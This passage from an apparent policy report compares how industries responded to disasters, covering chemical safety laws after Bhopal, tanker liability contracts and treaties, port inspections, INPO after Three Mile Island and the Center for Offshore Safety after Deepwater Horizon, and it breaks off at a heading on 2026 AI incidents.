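Governments also passed chemical safety laws, which, unlike the code, applied to every company above a certain size or with enough of a dangerous substance.

| Measure | Disaster | In force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US right-to-know act | Bhopal, December 1984 | October 1986 | 1 year 10 months |
| Responsible Care in the United States (voluntary) | Bhopal | Ratified October 1989 | 4 years 10 months |
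| US process safety rule | Bhopal | May 1992 | 7 years 5 months |
| US risk management rule | Bhopal | June 1999 | 14 years 6 months |
| First Seveso directive | Seveso, July 1976 | January 1984 | 7 years 6 months |
| Second Seveso directive | Bhopal | February 1999 | 14 years 2 months |

The quickest of these laws mainly required companies to disclose information. In August 1985 a leak at another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital, which added to the pressure on Congress. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act followed in October 1986. Companies had to tell local emergency planners which hazardous chemicals they held and, from July 1988, report their toxic releases every year. The act set no limit on emissions, and companies estimated their own figures. But it specified what they had to report and by when, and it allowed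 fines and citizen lawsuits. The release reports formed the inventory that later showed the weakness of Responsible Care.

Rules on how to run a plant took much longer. In November 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act and told two regulators to write them. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers, made companies analyse the hazards of their processes, maintain critical equipment and investigate near misses. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule, which protects neighbours, requires a company to estimate the effects of its worst possible release, run a prevention programme and plan its emergency response. The agency issued the rule in 1996 and gave companies three years to comply.

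Measuring these delays from Bhopal probably makes lawmakers look slower than they were. In October 1989 an explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers, and the process safety rule took effect two years and seven months later. Bhopal began the push for regulation, but it may have taken a disaster in the United States to complete it. None of these American rules covered plants abroad, such as the one in Bhopal.

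Europe already had a law on major industrial accidents when the gas leaked at Bhopal. In July 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin, which is highly toxic, over the surrounding towns. The European Community adopted a directive in 1982 that made operators of dangerous plants identify their hazards, prepare for accidents and report them. Member states had to apply it from January 1984, and after Bhopal they extended it in March 1987 to plants holding smaller amounts of certain toxic gases. The second Seveso directive, adopted in 1996, required companies to have a safety management system and governments to inspect them regularly.

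Nash suggests that industry codes serve mainly to deflect regulation. Responsible Care did not stop Congress from amending the Clean Air Act 13 months after members ratified the code. The new laws may account for some of the improvement after 1990 among companies outside the code. But the code seems to have softened the way regulators enforced the law. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that the workplace safety regulator made fewer, and possibly more lenient, planned inspections of members' plants than of others. Accidents and complaints do not trigger planned inspections, so members' recent safety records do not explain the difference. Members' overall chance of an inspection did not fall, because the regulator still inspected plants after accidents and complaints.

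## Shipping after oil spills: contracts, treaties and port inspections

Under their code, chemical companies were expected to manage their plants well and judged for themselves whether they did. After a disaster of their own, oil companies and tanker owners made the more exact promise to pay for spills up to a fixed amount, even without proof of fault.

On 18 March 1967 the Torrey Canyon, one of the first supertankers, ran aground off Cornwall in south-west England. It broke up over the next 12 days, and its crude oil fouled the coasts of Cornwall, the Channel Islands and Brittany. The British and French governments struggled to recover their costs. To win compensation from a shipowner, a government had to establish which country's courts could hear the case and prove that the owner, captain or crew was at fault. Britain urged the United Nations' shipping agency, now the International Maritime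 Organization, to consider changing the law, but the oil companies acted first.

### Two contracts to pay for spills

Seven oil companies, including BP, Esso, Shell and Texaco, owned much of the oil that moved by sea and ran a large part of the tanker fleet. By January 1969 they had the text of the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement Concerning Liability for Oil Pollution, or TOVALOP. An owner whose tanker spilled oil would clean it up or repay governments their reasonable cleanup costs, regardless of fault. ITOPF's *Celebrating 50 years* (2018), a history by the federation that administered TOVALOP, stresses that the agreement could not have worked without the protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, the shipowners' mutual insurers, which agreed to cover the new liability.

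TOVALOP took effect in October 1969, once owners of half the world's tanker tonnage had joined. Six months later the share was 80%, and by 1983 it was about 97%. The 2012 Bangladesh agreement similarly needed four large buyers to join before it took effect, but it never got them. TOVALOP's founders had the advantage of owning many of the tankers themselves and hiring others from independent owners. According to Temple, Barker & Sloane's *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Possible U.S. Adherence to Two International Conventions* (1983), a consultants' report for the US Coast Guard, the oil companies' contracts required hired ships to be in TOVALOP. Independent owners who stayed out risked losing the industry's biggest customers, and some ports also asked for a TOVALOP certificate.

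The oil companies added a second contract in 1971, the Contract Regarding an Interim Supplement to Tanker Liability for Oil Pollution (CRISTAL), which paid costs above the tanker owner's limit. Members contributed in proportion to the oil they received by sea, and by 1983 there were about 800 of them. Temple, Barker & Sloane estimated that membership would cost American oil companies only 0.15 cents a barrel if future spills resembled those of 1970 to 1980. Companies could pass that cost on to their customers, whereas a clothing brand that funded factory repairs faced an open-ended bill.

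Each contract had a counterpart in a treaty, which arrived later.

| Scheme | Who paid | In force | Time since the Torrey Canyon | Most it would pay per spill, end of 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOVALOP (contract) | Tanker owner | October 1969 | 2 years 7 months | $16.8 million |
| CRISTAL (contract) | Oil companies | April 1971 | 4 years | $36 million, including the owner's share |
| 1969 liability convention | Tanker owner | June 1975 | 8 years 3 months | $15.4 million |
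| 1971 fund convention | Companies receiving oil | October 1978 | 11 years 7 months | $49.6 million, including the owner's share |

The contracts at first covered only cleanup costs. In June 1978 the companies extended both to cover other people's losses, such as a fisherman's loss of a season's catch.

Claimants also had limited means of enforcing the contracts. Under TOVALOP, a claimant had a year to notify the owner and could, as a last resort, take a dispute to arbitration by the International Chamber of Commerce. Temple, Barker & Sloane nonetheless described it as less than a legally enforceable regime. CRISTAL offered claimants even less. Under the last version of Cristal Limited's *Contract Regarding A Supplement To Tanker Liability For Oil Pollution*, which covered spills from 1994 to 1997, members had obligations only to one another and to the company administering the fund, and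 that company was "the sole judge" of whether a claim was valid.

CRISTAL was a firm contract between its members. English courts had exclusive jurisdiction over it, and a member that left after giving six months' notice still owed its share for earlier spills. CRISTAL therefore bound the oil companies to pay into the fund more tightly than it bound the fund to pay victims. It was weakest on the third of the four requirements for a binding commitment, that an outsider be entitled to complain.

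### How the contracts paid a claim

On 1 September 1979, lightning apparently struck the tanker Chevron Hawaii in the Houston ship channel. The ship exploded and spilled about 750,000 gallons of crude oil, and the cleanup cost about $8 million. Both contracts applied, because the ship was insured on TOVALOP's terms and a CRISTAL member owned the cargo.

TOVALOP then capped the owner's payment at $160 per ton of the ship's size. The sums paid imply a ship of about 31,700 tons by the measure the contracts used, so the owner's limit was about $5.1 million. CRISTAL covered the remaining $2.9 million. It also refunded whatever the owner had paid above $120 a ton, about $1.3 million, because the oil companies had agreed to take on part of owners' costs. In total, the owner's insurer paid $3.8 million and CRISTAL paid $4.2 million. CRISTAL paid in March 1981, 18 months after the explosion, and nobody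 went to court. American law might have let the owner stop at about $5.3 million, leaving others to pay the other $2.7 million.

The difference could be much greater for a small vessel. After the barge Ethel H spilled oil in the Hudson River in 1977, the Coast Guard spent $1.034 million on the cleanup. By law, the tug owner's liability was based on the tug's size and came to $23,100. CRISTAL paid almost all the rest within 15 months.

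The contracts had gaps, however. CRISTAL covered a cargo only if a member owned it or had chosen to be treated as its owner, and many firms that traded oil at sea had not joined. When the Burmah Agate burned for nine weeks off Texas in 1979, its cargo had changed hands during the voyage and apparently fell outside the scheme. The contracts were also inadequate for the largest spills. The Amoco Cadiz spilled 223,000 tonnes of crude oil off Brittany in March 1978. The cleanup alone cost about $150 million, and the parties were still in court five years after the spill.

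### Slow treaties, and one that never took effect

The oil companies meant both contracts to be temporary. They designed TOVALOP partly as a model for the 1969 International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage, which likewise made owners liable without proof of fault, up to a limit. The convention also required member governments to turn away any ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil without adequate insurance, even if the ship's own country had not joined. Owners who wanted to use those countries' ports therefore could not avoid the rule by registering their ships elsewhere.

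As more countries joined the treaties, the contracts covered less. TOVALOP did not apply to pollution in a country that had joined the liability convention, and CRISTAL did not pay for anything the treaty fund covered. When governments raised the treaty fund's limit in 1979, the oil companies did not raise CRISTAL's, partly so that countries would still have a reason to join the fund. By May 1983 the liability convention had 51 members and the fund had 27. The United States had joined neither and still relied on the contracts alongside its own laws.

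A contract can bind companies as soon as they sign it, or once enough of them have signed. A treaty usually binds a country only after that country ratifies it, and takes effect only when enough countries have ratified. The 1969 convention took more than five years to come into force, and the 1971 convention took almost seven.

The first treaty on safety at sea did worse. The Titanic, which carried too few lifeboats for everyone on board, sank in April 1912 with the loss of about 1,500 lives. In January 1914, 13 countries signed a convention in London that called for enough lifeboats for all, a constant radio watch on many ships and a patrol to look for ice in the North Atlantic. The convention was supposed to take effect in July 1915, but the First World War began in August 1914 and it never did. Several countries put parts of it into their own laws, and the ice patrol went ahead anyway.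 Governments wrote a replacement in 1929, which took effect in 1933, almost 21 years after the sinking. Any treaty can lose its backers' attention between signature and ratification, though few are interrupted by a world war.

TOVALOP and CRISTAL covered such a gap and ended once governments had filled it. New versions of the two treaties, agreed in 1992, came into force in 1996. They raised the limits, covered empty tankers and paid for work to prevent a threatened spill, which reduced the contracts' advantages. Both contracts lapsed on 20 February 1997, after 27 years of TOVALOP. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching the World Hole appears in tanker spill cover* (1997), the owners thought the contracts were no longer needed or cost-effective, though an insurance broker warned that nobody was sure what would happen next. The United States, still outside the treaties, had passed its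 own Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

### The shipowners' agreements of 2006

Shipowners soon returned to voluntary contracts, this time to change how the treaties divided the cost. Under the 1992 rules, the owner of a tanker of 5,000 gross tons or less is liable for at most 4.51 million Special Drawing Rights (SDR) per spill. The SDR is based on several currencies and was worth about $1.45 in early 2006. Companies that receive oil by sea pay the rest through the treaty fund, now called the 1992 Fund, up to a total of 203 million SDR. Even a small tanker can cause a lot of damage, so the oil companies often paid most of the cost.

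In 2003 governments added an optional Supplementary Fund for the largest spills, which could raise oil companies' costs. Two years later, while governments considered revising the treaties, shipowners offered to share the overall cost about equally with them through binding contracts. The main change is in London P&I Club's *Small Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement 2006* (2006), known as STOPIA, under which owners of tankers of up to 29,548 gross tons accept a liability limit of 20 million SDR. Under a companion agreement, TOPIA, owners share the cost of the Supplementary Fund.

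The 1992 Fund did not sign STOPIA, but the agreement gives it a legal right to be paid, which is stronger than anything CRISTAL gave to outsiders. The Fund is the only beneficiary and is an experienced body with its own lawyers, so enforcement does not depend on thousands of victims.

The Solar 1, a tanker of only 998 gross tons, sank in the Philippines in August 2006 with 2,081 tonnes of fuel oil. IOPC Funds (2026), the secretariat that runs the treaty funds, reports payments of 1,091 million Philippine pesos, or £12.3 million, on 26,872 claims, most of them from the fishing industry. That is roughly three times the owner's treaty limit of 4.51 million SDR. Without STOPIA, the owner's insurer would have paid only up to that limit, and the oil companies would have paid the rest. With STOPIA, the 1992 Fund can recover its share from the owner's side, and the total is very unlikely to exceed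 20 million SDR, so the oil companies should end up paying nothing. Victims would have received the same compensation either way. Two claims were still in court in February 2026, one of them from 967 fishers who rejected the Fund's estimate of their losses.

By November 2025, 7,814 ships were in STOPIA. Every ten years the parties review who has paid. Under a trigger clause, they are supposed to restore the balance if either side has borne more than 60% of the cost. At the first review, in 2016, owners had borne 86%, according to IOPC Funds (2025), but the parties made no adjustment because a large South Korean case, the Hebei Spirit, was still unresolved. The next review covers the ten years to February 2026.

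### Inspectors whom the shipowner pays

Liability gives owners a reason to avoid spills, but limits and insurance weaken that incentive, so inspection matters a good deal. After the Erika spill of 1999, a French court limited the owner's liability to €12.8 million, about 7% of the maximum of €184.8 million available under the treaties (IOPC Funds, 2018).

The main technical inspectors are classification societies, private bodies such as Lloyd's Register in Britain and RINA in Italy. They set standards for hulls and machinery, survey ships and certify those that pass. Insurers and customers usually require a certificate. Many governments also let the societies issue official safety certificates for ships registered under their flags. But the owner chooses and pays the society and can move to a competitor, so a society that orders costly steel repairs may lose the client. Anthropic's choice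 of its own outside reviewers raises a similar concern.

The Erika, built in 1975, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 while carrying heavy fuel oil for the French company TotalFina, spilling about 20,000 tonnes. The ship had moved to the classification society RINA from another society the year before. In 2008 a Paris court convicted RINA, the ship's owner, its manager and the oil company, by then called Total, of a pollution offence. It found that RINA had renewed the ship's certificate after an inspection that fell below professional standards. France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. The convictions establish that the inspection was poor, but not that RINA did it poorly to keep a client. An inspector paid by someone else could also have missed the ship's corrosion, though it would have had less to lose by insisting on repairs.

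Convictions like RINA's are rare, and victims have found it hard to make a classification society pay. The American Bureau of Shipping had certified the Prestige, which spilled 63,000 tonnes of fuel oil off Spain in 2002. Spain sued the Bureau in the United States and lost. The 1992 Fund sued the Bureau in France in October 2012, but in February 2025 a court in Bordeaux ruled that the Fund had missed a six-year deadline, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPC Funds*. The Fund and the French government have appealed. If the ruling stands, a society that certifies a bad ship would risk little beyond harm to its reputation, at least where nobody sues in time.

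### Inspectors who work for the port

A country may inspect any foreign ship in its ports and hold it there until the owner repairs it, a power known as port state control. Public anger over the Amoco Cadiz spill led European governments to coordinate these inspections, and in 1982, 14 maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU). The memorandum is an administrative agreement, not a treaty, and relies on powers that each country already had. The authorities share inspection results and choose which ships to inspect according to risk, which makes it harder for a substandard ship to escape notice by switching ports.

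Port inspectors are much more independent than a classification society, because the shipowner does not choose or direct them. They can also penalize an owner immediately, without a lawsuit, by detaining the ship, which stops it from earning money.

In 2025 the Paris MoU's members carried out 16,474 inspections, found faults in 9,879 of them and detained ships 688 times, according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern* (2026). They also banned 19 ships from their ports. The Paris MoU (2026) reported a detention rate of 4.18%, up from 4.03% in 2024. Inspectors pick the riskier ships, so this does not show that 4% of all ships are unsafe, and the rise could reflect worse ships or better selection by inspectors. Asian and Pacific authorities, which have a similar arrangement, carried out a record 35,546 inspections in 2025, while their detention rate fell, according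 to Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*.

Inspection results also affect the countries where ships are registered. The Paris MoU places each flag with at least 30 inspections over three years on a white, grey or black list, based on its inspections and detentions in that period. It also publishes the record of each classification society that certifies ships for governments. A lenient society can therefore damage its public record, even though the shipowners who pay it would prefer leniency.

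### Inspectors who work for the customer

Oil companies inspect, or "vet", tankers before hiring them. In the early 1990s each major company carried out up to 3,000 inspections a year and kept the results to itself, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *International Oil Companies to Circulate Tanker Inspection Reports* (1993). Clothing brands also kept their factory audits to themselves before the Rana Plaza collapse. Thirty-four oil companies began pooling their reports in late 1993 through the Ship Inspection Report Programme (SIRE), which belongs to their trade body, the Oil Companies International Marine Forum (OCIMF).

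SIRE lets the ship's operator answer the inspector's remarks before other companies see the report. By 2014 the programme was receiving about 1,750 new reports and nearly 10,000 requests to buy reports each month, and the average ship had 2.62 inspections a year, according to slides by OCIMF (2018). Each oil company decides for itself whether to reject a bad ship, so the programme needs no joint decision to boycott an owner. An owner with a bad report could still lose much of its business because so many customers could read the report.

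The Erika spill also showed the limits of vetting. Total was convicted partly because it had vetted the ship carelessly. Shared reports might not have helped, because they covered how a ship was run and gave no pass-or-fail rating for its structure (MarineLink, 2000). In January 2000, a month after the spill, 41 oil companies offered to open the reports to European port inspectors.

Commercial pressure also worked against higher standards. Brokers said oil companies relied heavily on old ships because they would not pay more for modern ones, according to MarineLink's *Safety Charter Targets Old Tankers, Flags Of Convenience*. About a fifth of tankers between 10,000 and 50,000 tons were at least 25 years old. Traders expected the demand for tougher rules to fade with the outcry over the Erika, but it lasted long enough for the European Union to tighten rules on port inspections and classification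 societies and speed up the phase-out of single-hull tankers.

Tankers now spill oil far less often. ITOPF counted an average of 78.8 spills a year of more than seven tonnes in the 1970s, 45.4 in the 1980s, 35.8 in the 1990s and 6.6 in the 2010s. Nobody can say how much of that fall came from the contracts, treaties and inspections, because they overlapped with better ship design and navigation. The first large drop, in the 1980s, came before SIRE existed and while the Paris MoU was new, so neither can explain it.

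### Ships that avoid the system

All of these checks depend on ships wanting to use well-run ports, respectable insurers or the big oil companies, and a growing number do not. Comité Maritime International estimates that 600 to 1,100 ships belong to the "shadow fleet", which mostly carries sanctioned oil, often with doubtful insurance or none. Some of these ships pass along European coasts without calling at a port, so port inspectors never board them. The Paris MoU's chairman and secretary-general conceded that port inspections have "inherent limitations" against such ships (Shipping Telegraph, *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body*).

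Checking insurance certificates in port is not enough either. The Nesa R3, a small insured tanker, sank off Oman in 2013. Its owner and insurer refused to pay, so the 1992 Fund settled the claims and does not expect to recover the money. The container ship Amnah sank at its berth near Istanbul in December 2024. The harbour master's office had confirmed the ship's policy on the insurer's website, but the insurer, a Chilean company, denied that the policy existed, and the port operator had to remove the ship with its own resources. Since February 2025 Türkiye has required insurers of foreign ships to show that they are reinsured and have an international credit rating.

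## Which disasters lead to binding agreements

Clothing brands signed the Bangladesh Accord 19 days after Rana Plaza collapsed. Oil companies took 22 months to write TOVALOP after the Torrey Canyon ran aground, and American chemical companies took almost five years after Bhopal to ratify a code that no outsider could enforce. Political scientists have studied why only some disasters change policy, but they built their theories to explain governments, not companies.

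### Policy windows and focusing events

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the American federal government to find out why officials took up some issues and ignored others. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three mostly independent streams: the problems people notice, the proposals specialists have worked out, and the political mood. A crisis or a change of government can bring them together and open a "policy window". The window soon closes, and advocates without a proposal ready usually miss it.

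The American rule on offshore safety management fits this account closely. In 2006 the regulator began to consider requiring offshore oil companies to run formal safety systems, based on a standard that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, had developed in 1993. In 2009 it proposed to require only four of the standard's 13 elements. In April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the explosion destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 men. Six months later the regulator issued a rule requiring all 13 elements, according to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE 2024), which now regulates offshore safety.

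Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*. Birkland defines a "focusing event" as one that is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, strikes a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. According to lecture slides hosted by MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland's model is that attention to a disaster depends on media coverage, damage and deaths, the event's scope, how many people mobilise to discuss it, and attitudes to existing policy.

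The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes because there was more politics around earthquakes. Unlike hurricanes, earthquakes had a standing group of specialists with a preventive programme to promote. At congressional hearings not about a specific earthquake, witnesses talked mostly about the federal programme for reducing earthquake damage. At hurricane hearings, they talked mostly about disaster relief, whether or not a particular storm was under discussion.

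In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) also found that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field, and that interest groups then often try to widen the issue or contain it. In the garment industry, campaigners widened the issue by using each factory fire to question how all the brands bought their clothes, while Gap and Walmart tried to contain it by proposing programmes that retailers would control.

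Birkland measured attention, for instance by what witnesses told Congress, but not whether anyone signed an agreement or kept to it. These findings help explain when companies start negotiating, but are much less useful for explaining what they will sign.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The accident caused no immediate deaths, but it threatened every company that ran a reactor. According to a speaker in a National Academies volume, an industry committee soon proposed an institute to deal with how utilities operated their plants. That autumn a presidential commission also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". In December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

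*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill, describes how INPO worked three decades later. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. Roughly a third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more on preparation and review, and where possible they watched the plant start up or shut down.

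INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president told the chief executives of all 26 utilities every plant's grade in a private meeting. An executive whose plant had scored 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant serious operating problems and triggered a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

The public never saw the grades or the reports. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an audit for Congress, INPO officials argued that staff would speak less openly if their words might become public, and that a utility facing public criticism would aim to meet the rules instead of exceeding them. But in about 12 cases over two years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, decided not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned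 the utilities privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices anyway.

INPO has no legal authority over its members, so its power depends on that of other organizations. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for the industry, charges lower premiums for plants with better INPO grades. It also requires the utilities it insures to belong to INPO or to show that they have equivalent oversight, and none had ever left INPO. The NRC's inspectors must read INPO's reports on their plants, though they may not take copies or use the reports as a basis for regulatory action. If INPO finds serious problems at a plant, it notifies the NRC.

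These arrangements worked, though slowly, at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems, including employees asleep on the job. They returned for more inspections when the owner's response did not satisfy them, and their concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. An industry panel INPO convened then condemned the owner's restart plan. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

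INPO's inspections meet the definition of independent because a utility does not choose its inspectors and pays only its share of a common budget. But INPO is not binding in the way the Bangladesh Accord is, because outsiders cannot bring complaints and no court or arbitrator enforces its grades. According to slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more authority.

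The industry's record improved under INPO. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that a 1998 MIT study modelled INPO's effects and attributed fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full output to it. Federal regulation also changed after the accident, so INPO's share of the improvement is uncertain. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has complained that INPO did not inspect some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

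INPO's success may also have weakened public oversight. In the early 1980s the NRC cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. In 2026 the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and cited the strength of the industry's own safety culture to justify plans for fewer federal inspections.

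INPO membership is becoming harder to secure. Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs, but by April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. The utilities united in 1979 because an accident at one company's plant could close the others' plants. Most of the new developers have never built a reactor, and they have no running plants that could be closed.

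### Oil companies after Deepwater Horizon

The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill wanted the oil industry to create its own version of INPO. It pointed out that the government could make membership a condition of drilling, because the oil under federal waters belongs to the public. It insisted that the new body be separate from API, which lobbied for the industry and had a record of opposing stricter safety rules. But in 2011 the industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety inside API, whose website still hosts the center's page, *The Center for Offshore Safety*.

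The Center writes guidance, collects safety data from its members and accredits the firms that audit offshore operators. Unlike INPO, it does not send its own teams to inspect and grade companies. Its influence comes mainly from the government's safety rule, which requires each operator to have an audit every three years. Since June 2015, an accredited firm has had to lead these audits (BSEE, *Information to Lessees and Operators of Federal Oil and Gas Leases*, 2015). World Oil (2022) reported that the Center was the only body federally recognized to accredit auditors.

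BSEE reviewed 50 audits from late 2020 to 2023 and found that the average number of faults per audit fell from 9.4 in the second round to 7.8 in the fourth. But nearly all the improvement was in areas that already had few faults. In the five areas with the most, which include the upkeep of critical equipment, the average rose from 4.7 to 4.9. BSEE called this "stalled progress". It also found that operators often responded to a fault by correcting a document or restocking protective gear, without fixing the underlying cause.

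The audits have covered drilling rigs, the kind of installation that exploded in 2010, less thoroughly than production platforms. Of the 48 rigs at work in American waters in early 2023, auditors had never visited 24. They had visited an estimated 88% of the staffed production platforms in the deepest part of the Gulf. Rigs are harder to audit because they come and go on short contracts. An operator can argue that a newly hired rig has too little history to audit, or that auditing one about to leave is pointless. BSEE doubts that its current rules let it require audits in these cases.

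Membership of the Center is voluntary and incomplete. Its members accounted for 78% of offshore activity in 2024 but did not include Transocean, which operated the Deepwater Horizon, according to the blog Bud's Offshore Energy. The blog compared the Center's annual reports with federal records and found that the reports included only three of the 12 occupational deaths between 2020 and 2024. Five of the missing deaths occurred in 2022 at facilities whose operators were not members. The Center's first annual report had the same limit. It found no deaths in the deepwater Gulf but used only members' data from 2013, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *COS report finds US offshore operations safer, can improve* (2015).

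INPO and the Center both keep companies' results confidential, so secrecy cannot explain why INPO has had more influence. INPO includes every operator, shows each chief executive the other companies' grades, and has an insurer that charges more for bad grades. The Center has none of these advantages. Differences between the industries may also explain part of the gap. Nuclear plants are few, fixed and fairly similar, whereas oil companies vary greatly in size, drill in changing places and guard their technology from one another. With only one example of each, nobody can say how much a better-designed Center would have achieved.

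Some government reforms after the spill have not lasted either. In 2011 the Interior Department separated the office that leases offshore tracts from the one that polices safety, but it merged them again in July 2026. The department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* lists better safety and oversight among its aims. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that Democrats and environmentalists say the merger reverses a key reform.

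### Comparing the disasters

The table lists these two cases alongside the disasters in garments, chemicals and shipping, and two disasters that produced no accord. Where only one time appears, it is the time to adoption, except for Karachi, where it is the time until the agreement took effect.

| Disaster | Time to signature / to taking effect | Text ready beforehand | Harm traced to named companies | Outsiders who could enforce | Result |
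|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic, 1912 | 1 year 9 months / never | No | Yes | Governments | Treaty, replaced by one that took effect in 1933 |
| Torrey Canyon, 1967 | 1 year 10 months / 2 years 7 months | No | Yes | Claimants, by arbitration | Contract (TOVALOP) |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 9 months | No | Yes | None, but insurer and regulator add pressure | Industry institute (INPO) |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Law 1 year 10 months; code 4 years 10 months | Yes, for the code | Yes | Law: regulators and citizens; code: none | Disclosure law, then industry code |
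| Texas City refinery, 2005 | None | No | Yes | None | No accord; BP took on an outside monitor |
| Spectrum, 2005 | None | No | Yes | None | No accord |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Regulation 6 months; Center about 11 months | Yes, for the regulation | Yes | Regulation: the regulator; Center: none | Regulation and voluntary centre |
| Karachi, 2012 | 10 years 3 months | No | Yes | Unions, by arbitration | Contract (Pakistan Accord) |
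| Tazreen, 2012 | None in five months | Yes | Yes | None | No new signatures |
| Rana Plaza, 2013 | 19 days / same month | Yes | Yes | Unions, by arbitration | Contract (Bangladesh Accord) |

People could connect the harm to a named company in every case, so that link cannot explain why the results differ. It may still be necessary for a binding agreement, but we cannot check this from the table because it includes no disaster in which the companies stayed unknown.

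The number of deaths is also a poor guide to whether a binding agreement follows. Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, yet within nine months the nuclear utilities had set up a body that went on to inspect them more closely than their regulator did. Bhopal killed thousands, and the chemical industry responded with a code that had no real penalties. The death toll probably mattered within the Bangladeshi garment industry, but it does not predict which industries reach binding agreements.

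Having a draft ready seems to speed up the response to a disaster. The two fastest results, the Bangladesh Accord and the offshore regulation, both began from existing drafts. But a ready draft did not lead to a quick agreement after Tazreen or Bhopal, and the utilities founded INPO quickly without one.

The texts in the table divide most clearly by whether companies wrote them alone. Unions largely wrote the Bangladesh Accord, which was the model for Pakistan's, and governments wrote the laws. Outsiders could act on a breach of any of these. Companies wrote Responsible Care and set up INPO and the Center for Offshore Safety, and none of the three gave outsiders a right to enforce anything.

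TOVALOP is a partial exception, because oil companies wrote it and still let claimants go to arbitration. Governments were working on a treaty on the same subject, and Dunning thinks the tanker owners were probably trying to regulate themselves before governments did. A credible threat of law may therefore partly substitute for an outsider in the negotiations. TOVALOP's promise was also easier to make, because it covered payment after a spill, not inspections or repairs.

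### Disasters without accords, and accords without disasters

The table includes Rana Plaza and the Torrey Canyon because agreements followed them. If every case were chosen this way, every disaster in the table would be followed by an accord, however rarely that happens in general. Measuring how often it happens would require counting accords across a complete list of industrial disasters, and these ten cases are far from complete.

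Between 2005 and 2013, at least six disasters in the Bangladeshi garment industry each killed more than 20 people, but only the last, Rana Plaza, led directly to a binding agreement that took effect. These disasters are roughly comparable because the campaigners and many of the buyers stayed the same.

Oil companies have had many serious accidents that did not lead to an accord. An explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, and Britain responded with regulation. In August 2009 the cement seal failed in a well at Montara, off Australia, and the well blew out and leaked for two and a half months. Halliburton had cemented that well, and eight months after the blowout it cemented BP's Macondo well. Montara led to no industry accord, and the offshore industry had not learned from it by the time of the Macondo blowout.

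Even the company responsible for an accident may change little. BP had three dangerous accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, and its chief executive told staff the company would learn from them. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Investigators concluded that BP had not made the changes across the company that its own review of Grangemouth had identified.

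Some accords did not directly follow a disaster. American garment unions won the jobbers' agreements through years of bargaining. Shipowners signed STOPIA in 2006 while governments were considering whether to revise the oil spill treaties. Brands signed the International Accord in 2021 because the previous contract was about to expire and campaigners were pressing them. In each case the companies had reason to fear what would happen if they refused. The jobbers' agreements are the clearest example, because earlier disasters had shaped the other two. The Erika and Prestige spills had led governments to reconsider compensation, and the International Accord continued a program that began after Rana Plaza.

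Forestry is a useful contrast because its harm builds up gradually. Dunning cites a 2017 survey of 718 companies whose supply chains affect forests, in which 447 had made 760 commitments to reduce deforestation. A fifth of the commitments were dormant, meaning the company had missed its target date and reported no progress. Dunning finds no comprehensive binding scheme and doubts that a single event on the scale of Rana Plaza could occur in forestry. This suggests that disasters matter in producing binding agreements, but other differences could also explain the lack of one. Forestry spans many countries and products, and it has no obvious equivalent of the workers' federations that negotiated with the clothing brands.

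A disaster is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a binding accord. At most, these cases suggest that a disaster can make competitors willing, for a limited time, to accept a joint scheme they had refused before, and that the scheme is likely to bind them only if an outsider with its own proposal can impose serious consequences for refusing during that time. There is good evidence that most disasters do not produce an accord, but the evidence about outsiders is weaker because it rests mainly on the imperfect comparison between the Bangladesh Accord and the Alliance. Still, companies acting alone did not give outsiders the right to enforce safety inspections in any of these cases.

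## The AI incidents of 2026 and the voluntary accord that followed

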